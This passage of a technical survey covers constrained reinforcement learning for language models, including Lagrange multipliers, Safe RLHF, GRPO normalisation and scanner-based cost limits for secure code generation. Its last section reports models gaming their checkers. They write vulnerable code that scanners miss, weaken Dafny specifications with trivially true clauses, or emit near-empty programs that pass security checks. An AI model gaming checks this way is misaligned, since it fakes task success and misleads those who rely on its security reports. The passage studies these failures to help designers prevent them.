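The ordinary multiplier update is the integral term alone, with $K_I = \eta$. This term depends on the accumulated excess cost, so it is still high after the cost has come down. The proportional term depends on the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term depends on whether the cost is rising or falling.

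In the gradual version of the two-style example, adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ turns the outward spiral inward, and each circle then ends about half as far from the solution as it began. The proportional term also makes the multiplier noisier. If the true vulnerability rate is 10% and each batch has 100 programs, the measured rate typically varies by about 3 percentage points. This makes $\lambda$ vary by 0.03 through the proportional term, but by only 0.003 per round through the integral term with a step size of 0.1. The derivative term is even noisier for the same gain, because it compares two measurements.

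Optimistic methods replace the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, an estimate of the next gradient. Ding and colleagues proved in 2023 that a method of this kind brings the last policy to the constrained optimum, for policies small enough to store as a table. In the two-style example, applying the correction to both the policy and the multiplier makes each circle end about 7% closer to the solution instead of 8% further away. For the multiplier, the correction is almost the same as PID control. The corrected updates add up to the ordinary accumulated excess plus one extra copy of the latest excess, which is a proportional term with $K_P = \eta$.

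Li and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with learned scores for helpfulness and safety. They updated the policy with ordinary PPO and applied the correction to the logarithm of the multiplier. The corrected version ended within the safety limit and scored higher on both measures than the ordinary one. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes that made ordinary training unstable. The experiment shows that the correction works at these step sizes, but not that ordinary updates fail at moderate ones. It also did not involve code.

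### A single stable policy from a KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty described earlier, for moving away from a reference model, removes the jump from all A to all B at $\lambda = 0.8$. With penalty strength $\beta$ and reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy that maximises the penalised Lagrangian is unique, and Li and colleagues give its formula. In the notation used here, it is

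$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one treats each style as a single action with its average reward and cost, A scores $0.9 - 0.3\lambda$ and B scores $0.7 - 0.05\lambda$. With a reference model that uses both equally often and a strength of 0.1, the ratio of A to B is

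$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(A)}{\pi_\lambda(B)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.2 - 0.25\lambda}{0.1}\right) = \exp(2 - 2.5\lambda)$$

The best constrained policy needs a ratio of one to four. Setting $2 - 2.5\lambda = \ln 0.25 \approx -1.386$ gives $\lambda \approx 1.35$.

| $\lambda$ | Share of A | Vulnerable | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 27.0% | 87.6% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| 1.35 | 20% | 10.0% | 74.0% |
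| 2 | 5% | 6.2% | 70.9% |

The multiplier has to be 0.55 higher than 0.8 to offset the penalty's pull towards an equal mix. The share of A now changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so the update rule settles. If the model adopts the best policy for each $\lambda$, a step size of 0.1 removes about 1% of the remaining error per round near the solution. The final model uses A for one program in five, and a team can release it as it is.

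The penalty must be strong enough for the step size, because the share of A reacts more sharply to $\lambda$ as $\beta$ shrinks. In this example, a step size of 0.1 leads to a stable policy only if $\beta$ is above about 0.0005. Below that, the model swings between styles again.

A strong penalty can also keep the model below the limit when reaching it would earn more reward. If the limit were 28%, the best unpenalised policy would use A for 92% of programs. With the penalty, the model uses A for 88% even when $\lambda$ is zero, so it stays at 27% and earns slightly less reward.

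Primal-dual training can also fail to converge when its gradient steps are too large for the penalty. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, a KL penalty of strength 0.05, and step sizes of 0.6, where ordinary primal-dual updates fail to converge but optimistic ones succeed. A linear approximation around the solution suggests that ordinary updates would also converge with step sizes below about 0.24, if the primal and dual updates both use the previous step's values.

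### What the convergence proofs cover

Recent theory uses the same idea, but often replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. Ding and colleagues combined this bonus with a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero, and obtained one of the first guarantees for the last policy produced by a method that updates policy and multiplier together. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) extended this approach to any number of limits.

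Lu and colleagues' method is the fastest of this type that does not assume training starts from every possible state. In a test with two actions, where the best policy uses one of them 70% of the time, their method converged, while an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated throughout 1,000 steps.

The table shows Lu and colleagues' account of the proven growth in gradient computations as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks. It also shows what this growth implies for halving the error. It omits logarithmic factors.

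| Method | Computations grow as | To halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | about 1,000 times as many |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised, one limit | $1/\epsilon^{6}$ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier step | $1/\epsilon^{5}$ | 32 times |
| Lu and colleagues, the same from a good starting policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | about 11 times |
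| Lu and colleagues, policy almost fully trained each time | $1/\epsilon^{2}$ | 4 times |

These are upper bounds, so a method may do better in practice. They also depend on different assumptions. For instance, the $1/\epsilon^{10}$ result applies only to tasks with a fixed maximum length, which is not a drawback for text.

Pulling the multiplier towards zero helps it settle but makes the final policy slightly exceed the limit. The pull multiplies $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\mu$ each round, where $\mu$ is the strength of the pull, so $\lambda$ holds steady only if the cost exceeds the limit by $\mu\lambda$. In the KL-penalised example, $\mu = 0.01$ leads to $\lambda \approx 1.24$ and a vulnerability rate of about 11.2%. Training for a limit slightly below 9% would bring the rate back to 10%.

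No proof yet covers training on the scale of a code model. Lu and colleagues treat policies stored as tables or built from fixed features. Li and colleagues allow general policies with trainable weights, but prove only that training ends near the solution. The remaining distance depends partly on the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer, which is tiny for whole programs. For code, a KL penalty with moderate multiplier steps is probably the most practical choice, since many developers already use the penalty for other reasons. They would still have to measure whether the multiplier and the vulnerability rate have settled.

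## Multipliers inside PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO both convert scores into advantages before updating a model's weights. Adding a multiplier therefore requires choosing whether to combine reward and cost before or after that conversion. The choice matters little in PPO, but in GRPO the wrong order can cancel the multiplier's effect.

### Safe RLHF and the combined advantage

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the Lagrangian method to chat model training. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or harmful. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model, which should give harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one.

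PPO then estimates one advantage from the reward, $A^r_t$, and another from the cost, $A^c_t$. A single multiplier combines them:

$$A_t = \frac{A^r_t - \lambda A^c_t}{1 + \lambda}$$

Researchers usually call this approach PPO-Lagrangian. Separate value estimates for reward and cost are useful because $\lambda$ keeps changing, and a value model trained to predict $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date after every change. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ keeps the updates at a similar size. At $\lambda = 9$, for example, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9.

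This division also affects the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues put half of the penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so its weight in the combined score stays the same as $\lambda$ grows. Relative to $r - \lambda c$, the penalty grows in proportion to $1 + \lambda$. In the two-style example, suppose the penalty's weight after the division is 0.1. However large $\lambda$ becomes, the model still uses style A for at least 7.6% of programs, so at least 6.9% of its programs are vulnerable. It could never meet a 6% limit, even though only 5% of style B programs are vulnerable.

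The formulas in the paper clip the reward and cost terms separately, using PPO's minimum for both. This works for a reward but not for a cost. If a token has a positive cost advantage, the formula keeps lowering its probability after the ratio has fallen below the clipping range, but stops lowering it when the ratio is above the range. Combining the reward and cost advantages first and clipping once avoids the problem.

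The multiplier update works on the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive but slows its recovery from a low value. If $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.1 and the cost then exceeds its limit by 0.2, $\lambda$ takes about 1,100 updates to return to 1, compared with about 110 under the ordinary update. These figures assume a step size of 0.04, which Dai and colleagues used in two of their three training rounds.

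Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The team also collected new preference data in each round and added prompts on which earlier versions had failed, so the multiplier was not the only cause. A separate comparison tested the adjustable multiplier against seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

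*Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticises the cost model because, for $k$ answers to a prompt, training uses $k$ safety labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, and the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that earlier Safe RLHF methods had only empirical support, and proves that two new algorithms converge.

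### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

The simplest way to add a constraint to GRPO is to give each program the score $s_i = r_i - \lambda c_i$ and standardise the scores within the group. Suppose four programs for one prompt all pass their tests and two of them are vulnerable. The secure programs score 1 and the vulnerable ones $1 - \lambda$. The mean is $1 - \lambda/2$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda/2$, so the advantages are

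$$\frac{1 - (1 - \lambda/2)}{\lambda/2} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1 - \lambda) - (1 - \lambda/2)}{\lambda/2} = -1$$

For this prompt, training penalises the vulnerable programs equally at any positive multiplier, whether $\lambda = 0.01$ or $\lambda = 100$. At $\lambda = 0$, all four advantages are zero, so there is no penalty.

The multiplier also cancels in every group where all programs earn the same reward, which is common on very easy and very hard tasks. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method called Safety-GRPO whose reward is $-\lambda c$. With one constraint and ordinary group standardisation, its multiplier would always cancel. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, saw a related cancellation in a vision-language model, where the multiplier rose above 3 but harmful answers were no rarer than without it.

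The cancellation also stops training from trading reward on one prompt against cost on another. If a second prompt has four secure programs, two of which pass, its advantages are also +1 and −1 at any $\lambda$. A passed test on the second prompt then counts as much as a vulnerability on the first, however far the model exceeds its limit. PPO implementations that standardise advantages usually do so over a whole batch, which divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so the balance between prompts still depends on $\lambda$.

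If reward and cost both vary within a group, the multiplier has some effect, but it also changes the weight of the reward. Let $z^r_i$ and $z^c_i$ be the reward and cost standardised separately, and let $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined score. Then

$$A_i = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_s}\, z^r_i - \frac{\lambda \sigma_c}{\sigma_s}\, z^c_i, \qquad \sigma_s^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2 \sigma_c^2 - 2\lambda\, \mathrm{Cov}(r, c)$$

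Suppose the group contains four programs, one for each combination of passing or failing and secure or vulnerable. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 increases the weight on the standardised cost only from 0.71 to 0.95, while the weight on the reward falls from 0.71 to 0.32.

The covariance can also cause sudden reversals. Suppose two programs pass but are vulnerable, and the other two fail but are secure. The first two score $1 - \lambda$ and the others score 0. At $\lambda = 0.99$ the passing programs get an advantage of +1, and at $\lambda = 1.01$ they get −1. This small change reverses a full-strength update, even though the two kinds of program are almost equally good and the update should be close to zero.

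### Standardising reward and cost separately

Girgis and colleagues solve this in Constrained GRPO by standardising each score before applying the multiplier. With one constraint and a weight of 1 on the reward, the advantage is

$$A_i = z^r_i - \lambda z^c_i$$

For the four passing programs, two of them vulnerable, the possible methods give these advantages:

| $\lambda$ | Combine, then standardise | Standardise, then combine | Subtract the mean only |
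|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±1 | ±0.1 | ±0.05 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.5 |
| 10 | ±1 | ±10 | ±5 |

Girgis and colleagues make the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others. With one constraint, this is equivalent to dividing by $1 + \lambda$, as Safe RLHF does.

Their main theorem calculates how a group's gradient responds to the multiplier. Let $N_r$ be the group's average of each program's reward, minus the mean reward, times the gradient of its log-probability. Let $N_c$ be the same average for the cost. If the scores are combined first, the gradient is $g = (N_r - \lambda N_c)/\sigma_s$. For an ordinary multiplier, its sensitivity is

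$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{N_c}{\sigma_s} + \frac{(N_r - \lambda N_c)\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, c)}{\sigma_s^3}$$

The first term is the intended stronger penalty on high-cost programs. The second comes from the shared denominator and also depends on the reward. When every program earns the same reward, the two terms cancel exactly, as in the four-program example. With separate standardisation, the sensitivity is $-N_c/\sigma_c$, which doesn't depend on the reward or the current multiplier.

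Within one group, the shared denominator $\sigma_s$ is a single number, so it changes only the size of the update. Across a batch, it also changes the direction of the update because $\sigma_s$ differs between groups. The denominator therefore mainly distorts how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate standardisation with fixed weights, for a slightly different reason. Suppose two answers are judged on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the worse answer earns neither. Ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer earns one reward or both. Separate standardisation doubles the advantages when the better answer earns both. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate standardisation with an adjustable multiplier to robot control.

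### Tests in a grid game, driving and maths

In the grid game of Girgis and colleagues, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 board to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent has to stop to recharge its battery. When the researchers combined the scores before standardising them, the rates of both violations (stepping on lava and running low on charge) fell almost to zero early in training, although the multipliers stayed small, and the agent reached the goal less often. When they standardised the scores separately, both rates rose towards their 1% limits.

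The same pattern appeared in a test with fixed weights. When the scores were combined before standardisation, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum, whereas with separate standardisation the visits fell gradually as the weight increased.

The driving test used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car breaks a basic rule, for example by causing a collision. The maths test used GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

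| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | Constrained GRPO, scores combined first | Constrained GRPO, standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| GSM8K correct, 1.5B model | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| GSM8K correct, 3B model | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| GSM8K correct, 7B model | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

In every row, standardising the scores before combining them did better than combining them first. In the driving runs that combined the scores first, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed that target and kept improving its progress along the route. One would expect this if the multiplier had lost much of its influence.

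PPO-Lagrangian did better than Constrained GRPO on the synthetic driving scenes and slightly better with the largest maths model. It also avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of real scenes, compared with 95.7%, though its cars made less progress. Constrained GRPO's advantage is therefore partly that it takes fewer resources to train. For the driving test, PPO-Lagrangian had to train a second 3-billion-parameter model to estimate the expected scores.

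The correctness targets in the maths test were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. All the models met them on the training questions, but Constrained GRPO missed them at every size on test questions of the same kind, by 4 to 10 percentage points.

None of these three tests involves writing code. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, but with fixed reward weights and no constraints. On the CodeContests benchmark, separate standardisation reduced the share of programs that crashed or did not compile from 3.9% to 2.5%, and the pass rate stayed at 65.6%.

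In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, another team (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since used Constrained GRPO to train an agent for simulated visits to a family doctor, where it must refer high-risk patients to a specialist. The method did better than training without constraints, but the agent's safety was still far from clinically acceptable.

### What the multiplier measures after standardisation

Separate standardisation restores the multiplier's influence but changes its units. The multiplier update still compares the raw vulnerability rate with the limit, while the policy update uses costs divided by $\sigma_c$. In the two-style example, the multiplier that balances A and B at the 10% limit is 0.8 without standardisation and about 0.55 with it, if groups are large. The multiplier with standardisation no longer measures how many extra passed tests one more vulnerability would allow. A designer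 has to multiply it by $\sigma_r/\sigma_c$, which differs between prompts, to recover that figure.

Standardisation also gives rare violations a large weight. If 8 of 16 programs are vulnerable, each vulnerable one has a standardised cost of 1. If only one is vulnerable, its standardised cost is 3.87, and in a group of 64 it would be 7.9. With large groups, training on a prompt with vulnerability rate $p$ reduces $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or $1/\sigma_c$. Lowering the rate from 2% to 1% on one prompt then counts as much as lowering it from 50% to about 46% on another, although the second change prevents roughly four times as many vulnerabilities.

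This emphasis can be useful when even rare vulnerabilities matter, but it makes a mixture harder to maintain. Suppose the multiplier in the two-style example stays at its balancing value. If the model uses A slightly too often, vulnerabilities become more common, each one has a smaller standardised cost, and training pushes the model further towards A. Using A slightly too rarely has the opposite effect, pushing the model towards B. Without standardisation, neither style would have an advantage at that multiplier. A strong enough KL penalty can counter the drift that standardisation causes.

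Setting a minimum for the standard deviation limits the weight of rare violations. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) uses a minimum to stop advantages from growing without limit when a group hardly varies. The task is to manage a hybrid vehicle's battery over 3,605 steps and finish with the right charge. The method met the final requirement in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, but it also ranks attempts by how well they meet the requirement, so the minimum was only one of several differences. The standard deviation of an indicator cost never exceeds 0.5, so a minimum of 0.5 would divide every group's costs by the same number and remove the extra weight on rare violations.

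### Prompts on which every program is vulnerable

If all 16 programs for a prompt are vulnerable, every cost advantage is zero, just as every reward advantage is zero when all 16 pass the tests or all 16 fail. Zero cost advantages can be worse than zero reward advantages, because if only some of the 16 programs pass, training still makes those programs more likely, along with their vulnerabilities.

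The multiplier cannot correct this. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the model writes only vulnerable programs for 10% of prompts and only secure ones for the rest. The average cost is 10%, so a multiplier that starts at zero with a step size of 0.1 rises by 0.005 per round and reaches 5 after 1,000 rounds. It still has no effect on the prompts that produce vulnerable programs, because the cost advantage it multiplies is zero for those prompts.

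However, a high multiplier causes other problems. At $\lambda = 5$, dividing by $1 + \lambda$ cuts the reward's weight to a sixth, so the model learns more slowly to pass tests. Without that division, the first vulnerable program to appear in an otherwise secure group of 16 gets a cost advantage of about −19.

PPO has a milder version of the problem. Once its value model correctly predicts a 99% chance of a vulnerability, another vulnerable program provides almost no new information, so the policy learns little about avoiding vulnerabilities until it samples a rare secure program. At that rate, a GRPO group of 16 programs contains at least one secure program only about 15% of the time.

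A designer can get more secure programs by first fine-tuning the model on secure examples for those tasks, or by sampling more programs for them. A graded cost also helps if some programs have fewer flaws than others. The designer can also train only on prompts with mixed outcomes, as Han did, but must then update the multiplier from a separate measurement on all prompts, because the selected ones exclude both those that always produce vulnerable programs and those that never do.

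### Leaving advantages unscaled

GRPO can also subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r) - \lambda\,(c_i - \bar c)$$

With this version, combining the scores before or after subtracting the mean gives the same result. Before clipping, the expected update for a group of $G$ programs is $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient of the Lagrangian. That factor is the same for every prompt, so $\lambda$ keeps its original meaning. Groups with identical costs still provide no cost signal, but rare violations no longer receive extra weight.

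The drawback is that a score with a wide range can outweigh one with a narrow range. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Without division by the standard deviation, the trained model never used the correct format. It did so 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 81% when each reward was standardised separately. The difference in range probably explains part of this failure, and their fixed weights could not compensate for it. An adjustable multiplier would have kept rising while the model broke the format rule. A pass-or-fail test reward and an indicator cost also start with the same range.

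In Han's comparison on prompts with images, separate standardisation left 4.8% of answers harmful, against 6.1% for unscaled advantages, but it also moved the model about twice as far from its starting point in KL divergence. For code with pass-or-fail tests and an indicator cost, unscaled advantages are a reasonable first choice because the multiplier stays easy to interpret. This recommendation is based on the algebra, not on experiments with code.

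GRPO's standard loss also weakens the pressure against long vulnerable programs, and unscaled advantages do not correct this. *A Brief Overview* (2026) gives the loss as an average over each program's tokens, so each token in a vulnerable program of 1,000 tokens gets half the penalty of a token in a vulnerable program of 500. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the maximum length, instead of the program's length removes this difference.

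## When the checker is wrong or can be satisfied by unsafe code

A cost limit applies to the programs that a checker flags, which are not exactly the vulnerable ones because the checker misses some vulnerabilities and raises some false alarms. If both error rates stay fixed, simple algebra gives the true vulnerability rate that a limit permits. But training can change the error rates, because a model penalized for flagged code may learn to write vulnerable code that the checker misses.

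### What a limit on flagged programs permits

Suppose a scanner catches a share $s$ of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones. If a share $v$ of all programs is vulnerable, the share it flags is

$$s v + f(1 - v) = f + (s - f)\,v$$

If $s$ is larger than $f$, a limit $d$ on flagged programs therefore permits a true rate of

$$v \le \frac{d - f}{s - f}$$

With a limit of 5%, this gives:

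| Vulnerable programs caught ($s$) | Safe programs flagged ($f$) | True rate permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 4% | 2.2% |
| 5.6% | 0% | 89% |
| 50% | 8% | none |

In the last row, the scanner would flag 8% of programs even if all of them were safe. The multiplier then rises every round until it reaches its cap.

If the model can write empty programs, it can use them to meet the limit, because the scanner never flags them. Style B from the earlier example passes its tests 70% of the time and is vulnerable 5% of the time, so it meets a 5% limit on actual vulnerabilities, but the scanner in the last row flags 10.1% of its programs. Once the multiplier passes about 6.9, an empty program scores higher than a style B program, and the model can meet the limit by making about half its programs empty. Its pass rate then falls from 70% to about 35%.

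The difference $s - f$ also matters when a checker supplies the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call it $J$ in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, and explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by $J$. Learning slows as $J$ shrinks, stops at zero and goes in the wrong direction below zero. An adjustable multiplier can make up for a weak signal. If the scanner catches half of the vulnerable programs and has no false alarms, the multiplier that balances styles A and B rises from 0.8 to 1.6. But a larger multiplier doesn't help the scanner detect the programs it misses, so a 5% limit on flagged programs would still allow 10% of programs to be vulnerable.

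A designer who knows both error rates can adjust the limit. To get a true rate of 5% unsafe programs with $s$ = 50% and $f$ = 4%, the limit on flagged programs should be 6.3%. Adjusting the limit doesn't work well for a scanner that catches very little. With $s$ = 5.6% and no false alarms, the limit would have to be 0.28%. If the scanner wrongly flagged 0.3% of safe programs, no model could meet that limit without writing empty code.

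### What scanners catch in generated code

Lunghi and colleagues compared scanner warnings with independent security checks on working programs that three models wrote for three sets of Python tasks. SecEvalPlus includes security tests, BaxBench attacks the running application, and RiskyPy uses a language model as judge. The study gives models scanner warnings while they write but does no training, so it evaluates the checkers but not their effect when used with a Lagrange multiplier in training.

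Their figures let us calculate both error rates. Each cell below gives the share of vulnerable programs that at least one scanner caught, then the share of safe programs wrongly flagged.

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 5.6% / 7.7% | 5.3% / 5.7% | 4.2% / 2.3% |
| BaxBench | 87.5% / 75% | 41.5% / 31% | 32.4% / 36% |
| RiskyPy | 80.0% / 70% | 81.0% / 71% | 93.8% / 86% |

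In three of the nine cells, the scanners flagged safe programs more often than vulnerable ones. Two of these cells had only one and three flagged safe programs, so they don't prove that the scanners were worse than chance. The evidence is stronger in the third, where the scanners flagged 22 of DeepSeek's 68 vulnerable BaxBench applications (32%) and 35 of its 98 safe ones (36%).

On SecEvalPlus, both of DeepSeek's rates are below 5%, so a 5% limit would permit any true vulnerability rate. On RiskyPy, by contrast, the scanners catch most vulnerable programs but also flag at least 70% of the safe ones, so a model could meet a low limit only by avoiding code patterns that trigger warnings, whether or not those patterns are dangerous.

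A model that avoids those patterns may appear to improve more than it does. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of using scanner warnings with each of the three models. In all 12 comparisons, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only 2 of the 12.

In one of two experiments with DeepSeek, the researchers added each scanner warning to the prompt and had the model rewrite the code from the flagged line. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, while the share that worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner brought the second share to 63.5%, so much of the real gain may not have needed the scanner.

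BaxBench shows how a false alarm can damage a program. After a warning, models nearly always removed a required network setting, which made the server unreachable and caused both the ordinary tests and the attacks to fail. With warnings in DeepSeek's prompt, the share of applications that the attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. Even in tests based on real attacks, measured security can therefore appear to improve because programs have stopped working.

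### How a biased cost moves the multiplier

The formula assumes the checker returns yes or no. Many checkers return a probability instead, and Han gives a more general result that covers both. Let the bias $b$ be the average cost the checker returns minus the true rate of violations. When the multiplier stops changing, training is in one of three states.

| State | Multiplier | True violation rate |
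|---|---|---|
| settled | between zero and its cap | exactly $d - b$ |
| switched off | zero | at most $d - b$ |
| saturated | at its cap | at least $d - b$ |

For a yes-or-no scanner, the bias is $f - (1 - s + f)\,v$. Substituting this into the first row gives the earlier formula.

Developers usually judge checkers by how well they rank outputs, but a checker can rank every pair correctly and still give an average that is far too high or too low. The policy update relies on the ranking because it compares outputs with each other, whereas the multiplier update compares the average with the limit and so requires an accurate average.

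Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% on harmful answers to harmful requests and 10% on refusals of legitimate ones. A 4-billion-parameter language model estimated the probability of each. It ranked answers well but overestimated refusals, giving an average of 18% when the true rate was 2%. With this 16-point bias, meeting the refusal limit would have required a true rate of −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed Qwen3-VL-2B away from refusing, which worked against the limit on harm.

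The remedy was a calibration map, a function that corrects the reported probabilities without changing their order. Han fitted it to training answers that a larger model had labelled. About 200 labels for each question reduced the bias to around one percentage point. The table gives averages over three runs on 1,037 hostile prompts, with advantages standardised separately so that the multipliers kept their effect.

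| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% |
| both limits, uncorrected costs | 7.6% |
| both limits, calibrated costs | 4.8% |

Most of the improvement came from calibration, since the limits alone lowered harm by only 1.3 points.

Han also produced the three states on purpose with a different scorer, a commercial model called Jev. Raising Jev's probabilities to the power 0.3 makes them all larger but keeps their order. Both multipliers then climbed to their cap of 10 in all three runs. Raising the probabilities to the third power makes them smaller, and this switched the harm limit off. 12.2% of answers were harmful, no better than without a limit. With a calibration map, the harm multiplier settled and 5.8% of answers were harmful.

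Han's map should correct only the costs, not the reward. It assigns a single value to each range of probabilities, so many different answers get the same score. When it was also applied to the reward, it erased some of the differences that GRPO learns from, and harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% in a single-run comparison.

Calibration corrects the average cost but doesn't help a checker detect more vulnerabilities. For DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus, about 75% of the flagged programs were vulnerable, and about 61% of the unflagged ones. A calibrated cost would therefore be 0.75 with a warning and 0.61 without one. Avoiding a warning would lower the cost by only 0.14, and no program could have a cost below 0.61. The designer would still learn that the scanner cannot support a 5% limit, which isn't apparent from the raw count of warnings.

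### Errors that training creates

So far the error rates have been constants. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors are equally likely on all wrong outputs and equally likely on all right outputs, though the two rates may differ. A systematic error depends on something in the output, such as its format, so a model can learn to cause it. Scanner errors are mostly systematic, because a rule may recognise one way of writing a flaw and not another.

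Suppose a scanner initially catches 90% of vulnerable programs and has no false alarms. A 5% limit on flagged programs then permits 5.6% of all programs to be vulnerable. If the vulnerable programs it misses share a feature, training can make that feature more common. Once the scanner catches only 20% of vulnerable programs, the same limit permits 25% of all programs to be vulnerable, while the flagged rate in the training log is still 5%. Raising the multiplier makes this worse because it widens the score gap between vulnerable programs that the scanner flags and equally vulnerable ones that it misses.

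Egashira and colleagues tested such errors by adding faults to a perfect checker for long sums. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models dropped the format and learned almost as well in the end. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave, and accuracy stopped improving.

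Another faulty checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The first word was a harmless opening, while the second led the model into a style of answer in which it got the sums wrong. These outcomes depended on how often the word already appeared and how much it raised the score, and the checker's initial error rate did not predict them.

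These experiments concern rewards for arithmetic, but a missed vulnerability has the same effect as a wrongly accepted answer. In a constraint, misses are therefore more dangerous than false alarms, which may only slow training unless the task needs the flagged pattern, as on BaxBench. Not every systematic error does lasting damage, though. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which weak unit tests raised the training reward by more than 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tasks.

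A formal verifier is reliable about what it proves, but a model that writes its own specification can choose a weak one that is easy to prove. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. Their first reward checked only that the syntax was correct and that the verifier accepted the result. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add clauses that are always true, such as one stating that a number equals itself.

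In one program, a function searches a grid for a marked square. The reference specification requires the returned position to contain the mark. The trained model's specification requires only that the position be within the grid or just outside it, so a function that always returned the first square would also satisfy it.

The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. A specification qualifies if it accepts every input the reference accepts and guarantees at least as much about the result. The Dafny verifier can check both conditions. The results below are for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

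| Training | Verifier accepts | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| then reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| then reward for strength as well | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the acceptance rate by about 30 points but the rate of strong specifications by only 3. If a designer limited unverified programs to 10%, the model in the second row would meet the limit, although more than 60% of its specifications fell short of the reference. Some of these may be good specifications that the verifier could not compare with the reference. A CMDP could instead assign a cost of 1 whenever the strength check fails, but that check needs reference specifications, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in *Re:Form*. The model cannot weaken a specification that people write and an audit confirms is unchanged, but the proof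 still covers only what those people thought to include.

**Empty and minimal programs.** Methods for generating secure code can produce nearly empty programs even without reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four such methods and found that they often deleted the risky lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one case, the original program worked but let a caller write outside the permitted folder. The "secure" version contained only the imports and the first line of the function, and it would pass any security scan. Earlier evaluations missed this problem because they measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another.

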